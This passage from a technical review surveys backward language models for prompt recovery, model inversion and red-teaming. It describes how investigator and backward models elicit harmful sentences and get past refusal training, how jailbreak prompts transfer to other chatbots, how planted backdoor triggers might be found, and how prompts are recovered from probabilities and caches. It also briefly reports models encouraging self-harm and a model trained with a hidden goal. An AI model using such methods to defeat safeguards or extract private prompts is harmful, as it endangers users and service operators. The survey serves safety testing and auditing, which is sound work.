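A backward model predicts the prompt's last token from the output, and then each earlier token from everything after it, so it needs no separate prior or likelihood. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the posterior probability of the whole prompt. A perfect backward model that draws one token at a time therefore samples prompts in proportion to their posterior probability. In the example, it would write the question about France 57% of the time and almost never write the gibberish. A forward model can calculate the likelihood of any given prompt, but it needs some other method to find good candidates.

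A backward model learns the posterior in its training data. If it is trained on web pages, it learns what tends to come before "Paris" on web pages, including text from train timetables and novels as well as questions. It has no information about how a particular chatbot, the target, responds to each prompt. If the target wrongly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of Australia, the backward model is unlikely to propose that question.

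Researchers therefore have to test each candidate prompt on the target model. If they can see the target's probabilities, they can calculate how likely the output is given that prompt. Otherwise, they can run the prompt and compare the new output with the original. Testing removes bad candidates, but it can't supply a prompt that the backward model never proposed. This limitation matters most in searches for harmful outputs, where the target's behaviour may differ from anything in ordinary text.

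Training on the target's own responses reduces the mismatch. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected prompts, ran them on a target model and trained a second model to predict each prompt from its response. This "investigator" is a forward model that takes the response as input and generates the prompt in normal order, but it estimates the same posterior over prompts given a response as a backward model does.

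After this training, the investigator's prompts were on the right topic but didn't reliably produce the desired text. Li and colleagues trained the investigator further, rewarding prompts that made the target more likely to produce the text. In some runs, the investigator then learned to write mostly "repeat after me" followed by the text itself. Such a prompt is readable and makes the text likely, but we learn little from it about what else could lead to the same output. To get more variety, they penalised strategies that the investigator had already found. They also show that, with the right balance between reward, variety and fluency, the best possible investigator samples exactly from the target's posterior.

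### A backward model trained on the target's own text

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a true backward model. They argue that a model trained on natural text would infer prompts from its dataset rather than from the target's behaviour. Their main target was the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

Suhail and colleagues had the target model generate a random continuation of up to 256 tokens for every token in its vocabulary, with new continuations on each pass through the vocabulary. They reversed these sequences and trained a network of the same design on them, starting from random parameters. They then fine-tuned this backward model on 400 real user prompts and the target's responses, and tested it on 100 others. The prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long.

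The backward model recovered the exact prompt from a single response 64.8% of the time. O2P, an earlier method that trains a forward model to turn responses into prompts, did so 25.4% of the time. O2P scored slightly higher on similarity of meaning, at 89.4 out of 100 compared with 86.1, so its wrong answers were probably closer to the original prompts. When Suhail and colleagues ran the recovered prompts on the target model, the backward model's prompts reproduced the original response exactly 61.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for O2P's.

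The 64.8% figure for exact recovery needs some caution because it is higher than the paper's average token overlap of 63.6%. The paper defines exact recovery as producing a prompt identical to the original. An identical prompt has 100% overlap, so the average overlap can't normally be lower than the share of identical prompts. The "exact" score may instead be a share of matching tokens.

The results also depend heavily on the prior, meaning the sort of prompts the backward model expects, and not just on the target's behaviour. When Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned on 30,000 prompts from a different collection, BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, fell from 63.1 to 25.8 on the same kind of test. Exact recovery was only 17% for responses from Llama-2 7B Chat, which has a different tokenizer.

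### BayesPrompt

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) use a backward model only to start the search, then edit its guess using both factors of Bayes' rule. Their data are the Google questions in NQ-Open, most of which have answers only a few words long.

One copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned to answer the questions, and another was fine-tuned on the same question-answer pairs with the tokens in reverse order. The second copy is the backward model. Unlike LEDOM, which was trained backward from scratch, it had already learned to predict text forwards before fine-tuning.

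For each answer, the method works as follows:

1. The backward model reads the answer and writes a question.
2. The sampler proposes a random edit. It replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts a token with probability 0.2, or deletes one with probability 0.2.
3. The forward model calculates prior × likelihood for the old question and the edited one.
4. The sampler accepts or rejects the edit according to a rule called Metropolis-Hastings, then returns to step 2.

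Write π(q) for the prior × likelihood of question q, and Q(q′ | q) for the probability of proposing q′ when the current question is q. The sampler accepts the edit with probability

min{1, [π(q′) · Q(q | q′)] / [π(q) · Q(q′ | q)]}

The Q terms correct for edits that the sampler is more likely to propose than to undo. If an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, the Q terms cancel. The sampler then always accepts an edit that increases π, and has a one-in-ten chance of accepting an edit that cuts π to a tenth of its value. P(answer) would require a sum over every possible question, but the sampler never has to calculate it because P(answer) is the same for both questions.

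In the long run, this rule samples questions in proportion to their posterior probability. New tokens can come from the forward model, which uses the words to their left, or from the backward model, which uses the words to their right and the answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues kept the last question from each run. In their main results, they used the forward model to propose new tokens, so the backward model supplied only the starting question.

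### Readable questions, often the wrong ones

Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared their sampler with three methods that use gradients to choose tokens. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) tries promising replacements and keeps the one with the best score. GCG-Reg does the same but includes the prior in the score. GD-PEZ adjusts the vectors that represent tokens and converts them back to the nearest tokens.

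For 371 question-answer pairs, an AI judge rated the sampler's question the most plausible in 329 cases, GD-PEZ's in 23, GCG's in 13 and GCG-Reg's in 6. The sampler's questions were also the most fluent, as measured by the forward model, but they made the answer slightly less probable than the original questions did. GCG's prompts often made the answer more probable than the original questions did, but they were gibberish, as in the "Paris" example.

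The judge's verdict mainly confirms that the sampler writes readable text. The judge's instructions listed naturalness and non-English characters as criteria, which penalizes gibberish. The instructions also named the four methods, so the comparison may not have been blind. The three gradient methods also started from random tokens, while the sampler started from the backward model's guess.

The researchers also started the gradient methods from the backward model's guess, though the judge didn't rate the resulting prompts. All three methods produced more fluent prompts this way. GCG-Reg improved most and was only slightly worse than the sampler on both fluency and the probability of the answer. Prompts from GCG and GD-PEZ were still much less fluent than the original questions.

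This comparison suggests that gibberish has causes beyond the one the paper gives, which is that earlier methods ignored the prior. GCG-Reg included the prior, but from a random start it still produced prompts such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". A good scoring function therefore isn't enough if the search gets stuck before it reaches readable text. In a related result, *ADAPT* (2026) found that stronger penalties for unnatural text made it less successful at finding prompts that activate particular features inside a model.

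Many of the recovered questions are plausible but wrong. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title", but the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". Where the original question was about when Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, it produced one about when an episode of *Friends* came out.

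The paper shows 13 such examples, apparently with the forward model's reply to each recovered question. Only two of the replies match the intended answer. This may be partly because the model is small, with one billion parameters, and probably doesn't know many of the answers. If so, it would assign the right answer a low probability even when given the original question, and the likelihood would be a poor guide. Many questions can also have the same short answer, so no method could reliably recover the original question from it.

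It is also unclear how much the editing adds, because the judge didn't compare the final questions with the backward model's unedited guesses. The sampler eventually accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that it started in a region of high probability, but it could also mean that the sampler moves too slowly to explore other questions. Runs with forward and backward proposals ended with similar scores, but this is weak evidence that the sampler explored thoroughly, because every run began with a backward model's guess.

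### Sampling without a backward model

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, treated prompt learning as a sampling problem a month before Nando Tezoh and colleagues, who said they knew of no earlier work that did so. Zhou and Ou look for one instruction that explains several examples of a task, so they multiply the prior by the likelihood of each example's output. Their sampler uses gradients to propose new tokens and doesn't need a backward model.

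In one test, Zhou and Ou gave a small model four English sentences with translations into classical Chinese. Starting from random tokens, the best of ten runs produced a readable Chinese instruction meaning "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression". A prompt can therefore be recovered without a backward model, although one provides a convenient starting point.

The search was harder with a larger model. On a task that involved completing a line of poetry, a single run got stuck near a wrong answer. Zhou and Ou solved this by running several samplers at once. Some accepted bad edits more readily, so they could explore more widely and pass promising prompts to the main sampler.

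The method also improved instructions that another program had written for 24 tasks, raising average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.2%. On some tasks, accuracy fell even as the score on the few training examples improved, because the instruction fitted those examples too closely. The method requires a lot of computation.

### Recovering prompts from probabilities

More information about the output narrows the posterior over prompts. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed that a model's probabilities for the next token reveal much more about the prompt than the text it writes does. They replaced single words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms and found that these probabilities changed slightly even when the replaced word was far back in the passage. Many of the changes affected improbable tokens, which rarely appear in the text.

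Morris and colleagues trained a model with 222 million parameters to write the prompt from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Their model writes in normal order, so it isn't a backward model. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly for Llama-2 7B and 23% for the chat version. A similar model that received a sample of the chat model's text instead recovered none exactly.

An outsider can sometimes obtain the probabilities even if a service shows only text. Many services let customers raise the score of a chosen token. A customer can find the smallest increase that makes the token the model's top choice, then use it to calculate how probable the token was relative to the original top choice. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary takes very many queries.

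Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reduced the number of probabilities needed to recover a prompt. A model calculates all its token scores from its final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers, so the probabilities of a few thousand tokens contain the same information as the full set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate that about 4,600 probabilities can replace all 100,277.

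The saving made it practical to use probabilities from many steps of the reply. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat's output. All the methods were trained on general instructions, so the code prompts test how well they handle unfamiliar material.

| Information used | General instructions | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (O2P) | 21.1 | 16.9 |
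| Probabilities for 1 token (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4 | 8.2 |
| Probabilities for 1 token (Nazir and colleagues) | 24.3 | 3.2 |
| Probabilities for 16 tokens | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Probabilities for 32 tokens | 47.0 | 59.6 |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1 | 60.5 |

Later tokens help because some parts of the prompt may not affect the reply until well after it begins. Recovery was harder from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, with 32.6% of general instructions and 21.6% of code prompts recovered exactly from 32 tokens. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training hides more of the prompt.

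### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Someone who can see a model's hidden states may not need a prior. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, a transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different hidden state at its last token. Only one prompt then fits a given state, so that prompt's posterior probability is 100%.

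The recovery method SipIt needs the hidden states at every position. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier states, so the state at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps that token and repeats the process at the next position. In the worst case, it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but gradients usually lead it to the right token much sooner.

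SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SipIt also made no errors on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits, and it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower variant that chooses a token only at the end of each search. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2, and 97.5% when it searched longer and considered more candidates. SipIt reached 100% and was at least 27 times faster. The slower method's failures are easy to detect, because after a wrong token the mismatch with the observed states grows to about ten billion times its level in a correct recovery.

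Recovery is much harder from the last hidden state alone, even though that state identifies the prompt in theory. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate the state into a form that a second language model could use as input. The second model recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages and a smaller share of longer ones. The theory also assumes that the state's values are precise. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with the same last state at full or 8-bit precision, but some shared one when the states were rounded to 4 bits.

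These results matter for any service that stores or transmits internal states. Chatbots usually cache vectors for the tokens they have read, to avoid recalculating them. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple linear formula could identify each token from its cached vector. The formula typically identified 50% to 80% of tokens, and 100% in the first layer of one model, Kimi-VL. The paper concludes that a cache needs the same protection as the prompt itself.

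## Can a backward model find inputs that make another model misbehave?

A backward model can find inputs that trigger misbehavior in a small model that only continues text. In the first study of the idea, Pfau and five co-authors got better results with a backward model than with a leading gradient-based search. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a current chatbot or on a model with a planted flaw. Recent work on chatbots mostly uses forward models.

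### Starting from the failure

Developers want to find a model's failures before its users do, but the worst failures may be too rare to show up in tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If one request in ten million gets a dangerous reply, a test of 10,000 typical requests has a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a service that handles a billion requests will give about 100 such replies.

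Jones and colleagues forecast these risks by estimating how likely each test request is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest probabilities. A forecast can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but an example of the failure is more useful for fixing it. According to the summary of *BLOOM-WILT*, a recent method for finding rare failures, developers can study a transcript to find the cause of a failure and use it to train the model or a monitor.

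A backward model lets testers start from the failure. They choose a statement that the target model should never write, and the backward model generates text likely to come before it. The testers then check how likely the target model is to write the statement after each of these texts. This shortens the search because they no longer run nearly all their tests on harmless requests, but they have to know which failure they are looking for.

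### Toxic statements from a small model

Pfau and colleagues used a backward model with 160 million parameters to search for text after which a forward model would give a high probability to a toxic statement. Their main target was Pythia-160m, a research model of the same size. The backward model guided a beam search, which extends several promising candidates at once and drops the weakest.

They found that the backward model's prompts made the toxic statement more probable than did prompts from GCG, the gradient-based method that often produces gibberish.

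This result is surprising because GCG directly optimizes the quantity the researchers measured and can use the target's weights to do so. The backward search doesn't need the weights, as Pfau and colleagues note in their code's description. A likely explanation, which fits the BayesPrompt experiments, is that GCG gets stuck in a poor region of the space of possible prompts, while the backward model starts in a good one.

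The backward model's prompts were also more likely than GCG's to elicit toxic responses from Llama 2, a larger model that was not used in the search. Natural text probably transfers well because different models learn similar associations from it.

The Pfau paper's abstract exists in two versions. The earlier one names the models and describes a search for "worst-case inputs". The later one, on the conference page, omits the model names and the Llama 2 result and puts more emphasis on finding prompts in natural language. It still reports better results than gradient-based methods, but adds that they came "despite the inherent difficulty of reverse prediction".

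The arrow of time probably doesn't cause that difficulty, because it is only a small difference in loss. A harder problem is that many texts can lead to the same statement, and only some of them will work on a particular target model.

### Models that refuse

Pythia-160m suits a backward search unusually well because it was trained only to continue text. If insults in ordinary documents often follow a quarrel, prompting the model with a quarrel is a good way to get an insult. Developers also train chatbots to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests, so the same prompt may get a polite reply from a chatbot. A backward model trained only on web pages does not account for the effects of this extra training.

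Li and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit research lab Transluce, dealt with this by training their investigator, a forward model, first on the target's responses and then with rewards for prompts that worked. The investigator and the target were both Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters.

The table shows how often the investigator succeeded before and after the reward training, in per cent. Each test allowed 25 candidate prompts.

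| Desired output | Number of tests | Response-to-prompt training only | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact harmful sentence | 574 | 2.6 | 98.8 |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 50 | 42 | 98 |
| A common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Behaviour described in a psychiatric manual | 3,804 | 75.5 | 80.6 |

The third column is the most relevant to backward models, because at that stage the investigator does the same job as a backward model trained on the target's responses. Li and colleagues call it "a reverse model" in the abstract of the published version.

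This first stage alone did almost as well as the full method on misconceptions and psychiatric behaviours. It did much worse on harmful requests and almost never produced the exact harmful sentences. One likely reason is refusal training, and another is that these sentences look very different from the ordinary chatbot responses the investigator learned from. A backward model would face both problems, and would probably also need feedback from the target to overcome them.

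Some of the successes are less alarming than the percentages make them seem. To get an exact harmful sentence, the investigator often included it in the prompt and told the target to repeat it. This shows that the target will repeat an offensive sentence on request, but not that it would write one in a normal conversation. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the automatic grader for harmful requests produced some false positives.

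Their two published examples of misconceptions came from very different prompts. An ordinary question about bullfighting drew a response suggesting that the colour of the cape provokes the bull. The other prompt was a first-person story about turning into a vampire, which the target continued with an explanation of how vampire saliva changes DNA. The bullfighting claim is a factual error that a user might believe, while the vampire passage looks more like fiction that the grader counted as a false claim.

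### What the investigator had already seen

The investigator's success also depended on which conversations it learned from. For most of the work on harmful outputs, Li and colleagues trained the investigator on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It may have learned from users who were trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards. To check, they repeated the training with UltraChat, whose conversations are entirely machine-generated.

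The investigator still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests with its original target, but its prompts worked less well on other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success fell from 26% to 0%. With GPT-4o, it fell from 16% to 8% when the prompt came from the user, and from 28% to 0% when the prompt replaced the developer's instructions. Part of the transfer to these models may therefore have come from methods people had already invented.

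Ordinary web text would contain relatively few attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so a backward model trained on it could be worse at defeating them but better at finding failures that ordinary users might run into by accident. The second use matters more to a developer worried about rare failures in normal use.

### Cost and readability

No published experiment compares a backward model with an investigator on the same target, so only a rough comparison is possible. Both do most of their computation in advance, whereas GCG starts a new search for every output.

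An investigator takes less compute to build than a large backward model. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with eight graphics processors, starting from published forward models. Even an investigator with one billion parameters found prompts for all the harmful sentences and for 84% of the harmful requests. Yin and colleagues trained the larger LEDOM model from random parameters on 64 processors for about 628 hours, or roughly 40,000 processor-hours.

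But a backward model can be smaller than that, like the 160-million-parameter model. It can also start from a forward model, as in BayesPrompt, and testers can use it on many targets without retraining it. An investigator, by contrast, is trained against one target, and its success on other models varies widely.

Both methods usually produce readable prompts, unlike GCG. Readability matters because gibberish is easy to detect and real users are unlikely to type it. However, reward training can make prompts less readable. Some of the investigator's published prompts contain misspellings and pointless repetition, and the investigator began to produce gibberish when trained for too long. A backward model without reward training should stay closer to natural text but propose more prompts that don't work.

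Researchers could combine the two approaches by using the reward to train a backward model in much the same way, since the reward depends only on the finished prompt.

### When almost every attempt fails

Reward training has its own difficulty with very rare behaviours. If none of the target's responses shows the behaviour, every prompt gets the same reward and the investigator learns nothing. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's later work, describes a solution that samples from a second model, called a proposal model, instead of waiting for the target to show the behaviour.

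This gives a lower bound on how often the target shows the behaviour. One standard way to obtain such a bound uses the target's probability p(y) for each response y and the proposal model's probability q(y). If every response from the proposal model shows the behaviour, then

ln P(behaviour) ≥ average of [ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

where the average is over responses from the proposal model. The two sides are equal if the proposal model writes exactly the responses that the target would give on the occasions when it misbehaves.

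Suppose a new prompt raises the chance of the behaviour from one in a million to one in 100,000. A hundred samples from the target would almost certainly not show the behaviour with either prompt. With an ideal proposal model, the bound rises from −13.8 to −11.5, so the investigator can tell that the new prompt is better.

Transluce calls its version the propensity bound. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, investigator models trained with it wrote realistic prompts for models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and some ordinary-looking prompts led models to encourage self-harm. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (July 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in leading open-weight models, from inventing a user's name to giving obviously dangerous advice. Transluce used automated methods to find these patterns, and reports that such behaviours have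 become harder to find as models have improved.

A backward model could help start such a search by suggesting prompts that at least resemble the right context. The search would still need a good reward, because the backward model's suggestions don't depend on how the target model behaves.

### Changing the output instead of the input

Testers can also look for failures without finding a special input. *BLOOM-WILT* builds on Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations from a description of a behaviour. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 leading models on four behaviours, and developed the tests in only a few days.

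BLOOM-WILT changes how the tester samples the target's replies. At each token, it combines the target's normal probabilities with its probabilities when told to misbehave, and rules out tokens whose normal probability is too low. In a test on Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model, an AI judge rated how strongly the replies encouraged self-harm. All the methods below had the same computing budget.

| Method | Average rating (%) |
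|---|---|
| Repeated ordinary conversations, keeping the worst | 51.0 |
| Beam search for text to add to the user's message | 31.7 |
| Revising the user's strategy after each attempt | 66.2 |
| Changing how the tester samples the replies | 99.5 |

The beam search did worse than repeating the conversation. Its candidates came from a forward model that was continuing the user's message. The experiment didn't include a backward model, which would choose candidates conditioned on the harmful reply, so the result isn't evidence against backward search.

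The last method finds harmful replies that the target could give by chance, but not inputs that make those replies likely. A developer who wants to know which users are at risk still has to search over inputs.

### Secret triggers

Someone with access to a model's training can deliberately plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. There appears to be no published test of whether a backward model can find such a trigger.

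A backward model trained on ordinary text would probably fail to find an artificial trigger. If the trigger is five tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and ordinary text gives no reason to expect the right one before the planted response. The model would instead generate text that would naturally come before that response.

Checking the proposals on the target may not help either. A beam search makes progress only if a partly correct prompt scores better than a wrong one. If the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, a prompt with four correct tokens scores no better than a prompt with none, so the search can't tell which prompts to keep. Gradient methods might detect a weak signal inside the network. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on a competition to find planted triggers, describes several methods,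 including GCG.

Training the backward model on the target's own output would help only if the prompts used to collect that output included the trigger. The PTP method from the previous section samples text after each token in the vocabulary, so it would cover a one-token trigger, but it would be very unlikely to generate a trigger made of several unrelated tokens.

A backward model is more likely to find a backdoor's trigger if investigators have the data that planted the backdoor. A forward model trained on that data learns to produce the response after the trigger, so a backward model trained on it would learn to produce the trigger from the response. If the response always has the same wording, a text search of the data would find the trigger with less computation, so a backward model would be more useful when the wording varies.

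In every case, the testers need to know or guess the planted response. They also need a way to recognise the real trigger, because other prompts, such as a request to repeat the planted words, can produce the same response. They could run each prompt on a similar model without the backdoor. A prompt that produces the response on both models is probably not the trigger.

Often nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that investigate a model trained to have a hidden goal, using conversations, data analysis and tools for examining its internals. A single agent identified the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. An agent that suspects a particular output could use a backward model to look for prompts that lead to it, but a backward model couldn't replace the open-ended investigation.

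### Harmful text from LEDOM

A backward model can also write harmful text itself, as LEDOM did when it supplied instructions for making a fictional drug. Yin and colleagues attribute this to safeguards being designed for left-to-right generation, but they describe no safety training that LEDOM could have bypassed. To show that direction matters, they would have to compare forward and backward models that had equivalent safety training.

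There is still good reason to expect a difference, because chatbots usually refuse in the first sentence of a reply, before they have written anything harmful. A backward model writes that sentence last, so even one that had learned to refuse could write the harmful part first. Yin and colleagues recommend filters that take the direction of generation into account. A filter that checks the complete text could work as usual, but one that checks the text during generation would have to recognise harmful instructions from their final steps.

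## Can a backward model judge what a forward model writes?

A backward model can help choose the best of a forward model's answers and catch harmful ones. Most of the benefit comes from scoring the question instead of the answer, which a forward model can also do. Training the scorer backwards improved the results further on some tests but not others.

### Answers that would suit any question

Reverse scoring rates an answer by how probable it makes the question. "That depends on several factors" could answer thousands of questions, so it makes each only slightly more likely. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" could answer far fewer, so it raises the probability of each one more.

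Yin and colleagues combine this with ordinary forward scoring. If x is the question and y a candidate answer, their score R is given by

log R = (1 − λ) · log P(y | x) + λ · log P(x | y)

The forward model supplies the first probability and LEDOM the second. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule, which also underlies prompt recovery, says that log P(x | y) equals log P(y | x) + log P(x) − log P(y). Substituting this gives

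log R = log P(y | x) − λ · log P(y) + λ · log P(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. P(y) is the probability of the answer when nobody has seen the question. The middle term therefore counts against answers that are common everywhere. In this example with made-up numbers, the scores leave out the constant term:

| Answer | Probability given the question | Probability without the question | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
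|---|---|---|---|---|
| That depends on several factors. | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | −7.6 | 1.6 |

Forward scoring alone prefers the vague answer. The specific one overtakes it as soon as λ exceeds 0.1.

The penalty depends on how generic an answer is, not on whether it is true. A backward model can infer the same question from "Water boils at 50 °C at sea level" as from the correct answer, so only the forward term can lower the false answer's score. Restating the question in the answer can also raise the reverse score, because the backward model then has little left to predict.

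### The noisy channel

Yin and colleagues trace the idea to Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and to later work on machine translation. A noisy-channel translator treats a French sentence x as a garbled version of an English sentence y and looks for the y with the highest P(x | y) · P(y). The first factor measures how well the translation accounts for the French, and the second measures how plausible it is as English.

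The combined score is a version of this rule with less weight on the second factor. Bayes' rule also lets us write it as

log R = log P(x | y) + (1 − λ) · log P(y) + constant

With λ = 0, this is the full noisy-channel rule. Raising λ weakens the preference for probable sentences. A translator needs that preference to keep the output fluent, but a chatbot's candidate answers are usually fluent already, so the preference mostly favours bland ones.

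With λ = 1, the score ranks answers by log P(y | x) − log P(y), the pointwise mutual information between question and answer. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) used mutual information to make chatbot replies more varied, long before anyone trained a large backward model.

As with multiple-choice questions, a perfect forward model could make the same correction on its own, so a backward model helps only if its estimates are more accurate than the forward model's or its errors are different.

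### Time-Reversed Language Models

*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind and the Indian Institute of Science, is the broadest test. It compares several ways of scoring a question given its answer. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues call all the models that do this Time-Reversed Language Models, although only some learned to predict text backwards.

TRLM-Ba is a true backward model, pre-trained from scratch on reversed tokens. TRLM-Fo is an ordinary forward model that takes the answer, followed by a phrase such as "is the answer to", and calculates the probability of the question. TRLM-FoBa was trained on sequences that alternated between normal and reversed order, so it can score in either direction. All three use the design of Google's PaLM 2 models and, after pre-training, were fine-tuned to follow instructions on the same dataset.

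Yerram and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect reverse scores to help. Suppose we adjust a forward model to favour answers with a high score, while keeping it close to its original distribution. If the score is the model's own log-probability, the new distribution is proportional to P(y | x) raised to a power above 1, which only makes likely answers more likely, as lowering the sampling temperature would. If the score comes from a backward model, the new distribution is proportional to P(y | x) · P(x | y)^α, where α is positive. The second factor can rule out an answer to which the forward model gives a high probability.

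They illustrate this with a forward model that confuses questions differing in one token. Asked for the capital of Austria, such a model might describe the capital of Australia. Their backward model likewise confuses answers that differ in one token. If different questions always have answers that differ in more than one token, a wrong answer never leads back to the original question, so the reverse score eliminates that answer.

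The condition often fails for short or numerical answers. "How many days are there in June?" and "How many days are there in July?" differ by one word, and so do their answers, "30 days" and "31 days". The backward model could confuse the two answers and fail to reject the wrong one. The authors describe their assumptions as stylised.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

The first practical test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 responses to each instruction, and each scoring method picked one of the 16. GPT-4 then compared the chosen response with one of its own. The main measure is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen responses won, adjusted for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

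Responses chosen by the backward model won 32.4% of the time, compared with 27.1% for responses chosen using Gemini's own probabilities and 24.4% for a single response without any selection. Scoring the responses with a separate forward model in the usual direction brought no improvement, with a win rate of 24.3%.

The advantage was smaller in two further tests, which used responses from Mixtral models. For Mixtral 8x22B, the backward model's choices won 31.8% of comparisons and Mixtral's own choices won 30.7%. For the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, whose responses were compared with the larger model's, the figures were 44.1% and 43.6%. Without the adjustment for length, the difference for 8x7B would be about five points instead of half a point. This suggests that reverse scoring tends to pick longer responses, which fits the formula, because each extra token lowers the total probability of an answer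 but doesn't directly lower the probability of the question.

### Finding sources and documents

Yerram and colleagues next used the models to find the sentence in a news article that supports a given line of its summary. They tried three kinds of search. The simplest scores every sentence separately. The second repeatedly splits the article in half and keeps the half that scores higher, which takes far fewer calculations. The third removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the score of the remaining text drops.

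Each result received a score for its similarity to the summary line, measured mainly with an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Nobody checked whether the chosen sentences support the summary.

They also tested whether the models could find documents that answer a question. MS MARCO has about 101,000 questions with ten short passages each. NF-Corpus has 323 medical questions in plain English and about 3,600 technical documents. Both tests use NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

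The table gives the main results from all these tests. In the second column, a forward model scores the text it has to choose. In the other two columns, the model scores the fixed text, which is the instruction, the summary line or the question.

| Test | Forward model, usual scoring | Forward model, reverse scoring | Backward model, reverse scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses by Gemini Pro 1.0 (% won) | 24.3 | 29.2 | 32.4 |
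| Responses by Mixtral 8x22B (% won) | 28.7 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Responses by Mixtral 8x7B (% won) | 40.1 | 42.1 | 44.1 |
| Supporting sentence, one at a time | 9.3 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| Supporting passage, by halving | 5.9 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Supporting sentence, by leaving one out | 4.7 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| MS MARCO (NDCG@10) | 53.0 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| NF-Corpus (NDCG@10) | 3.9 | 48.1 | 43.2 |

The scores in the second column are probably very low because the usual method compares the probabilities of different texts, so a short or predictable document gets a high score whatever the question is. Reverse scoring compares the probability of the same question after each document, so the documents' length and style matter much less. The usual scores in this comparison are not corrected for each document's prior probability.

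Yerram and colleagues explain the results differently, arguing that it is harder to go from a text with little information, such as a summary, to one with a lot, such as an article. Either way, the direction of training isn't the cause. When a backward-trained model scored article sentences from the summary line, it did as badly as the forward model, with 7.6 in the sentence-by-sentence search.

### How much does backward training add?

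The difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of backward training, because both models score the same text. The backward model does better in five of the eight rows and worse in three. In six rows, switching the forward model to reverse scoring helps more than replacing it with a backward model.

The strongest evidence for backward training comes from MS MARCO, where the test covered a very large number of questions. The backward model ranked a relevant passage first 28.4% of the time, compared with 21.1% for usual scoring and 20.4% for the prompted forward model. On NF-Corpus, however, the prompted forward model leads by almost five points. The differences in the reranking tests are small relative to their uncertainty, since the unadjusted win rates have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points.

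The prompt may also affect the comparison. "Is the answer to" is an unusual way to introduce a question, and the forward model might do better with other wording. The backward model's prompt puts the question before the answer, which is a more natural order, but it also needs a linking phrase such as "is answered by".

The model trained in both directions needs fewer resources than two separate models. When it scored backwards, it came within about 1.3 points of the purely backward model in all three reranking tests and was slightly ahead in both tests with Mixtral.

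### Reverse Reward on mathematics

Yin and colleagues applied their combined score, Reverse Reward, to mathematics. They first fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 worked problems from OpenMathInstruct-2. They then had three forward models write candidate solutions and used the score to pick one for each problem.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Greedy" means the forward model wrote one solution, always choosing the most probable next token. "Random" means a random choice from the candidates.

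| Model and method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
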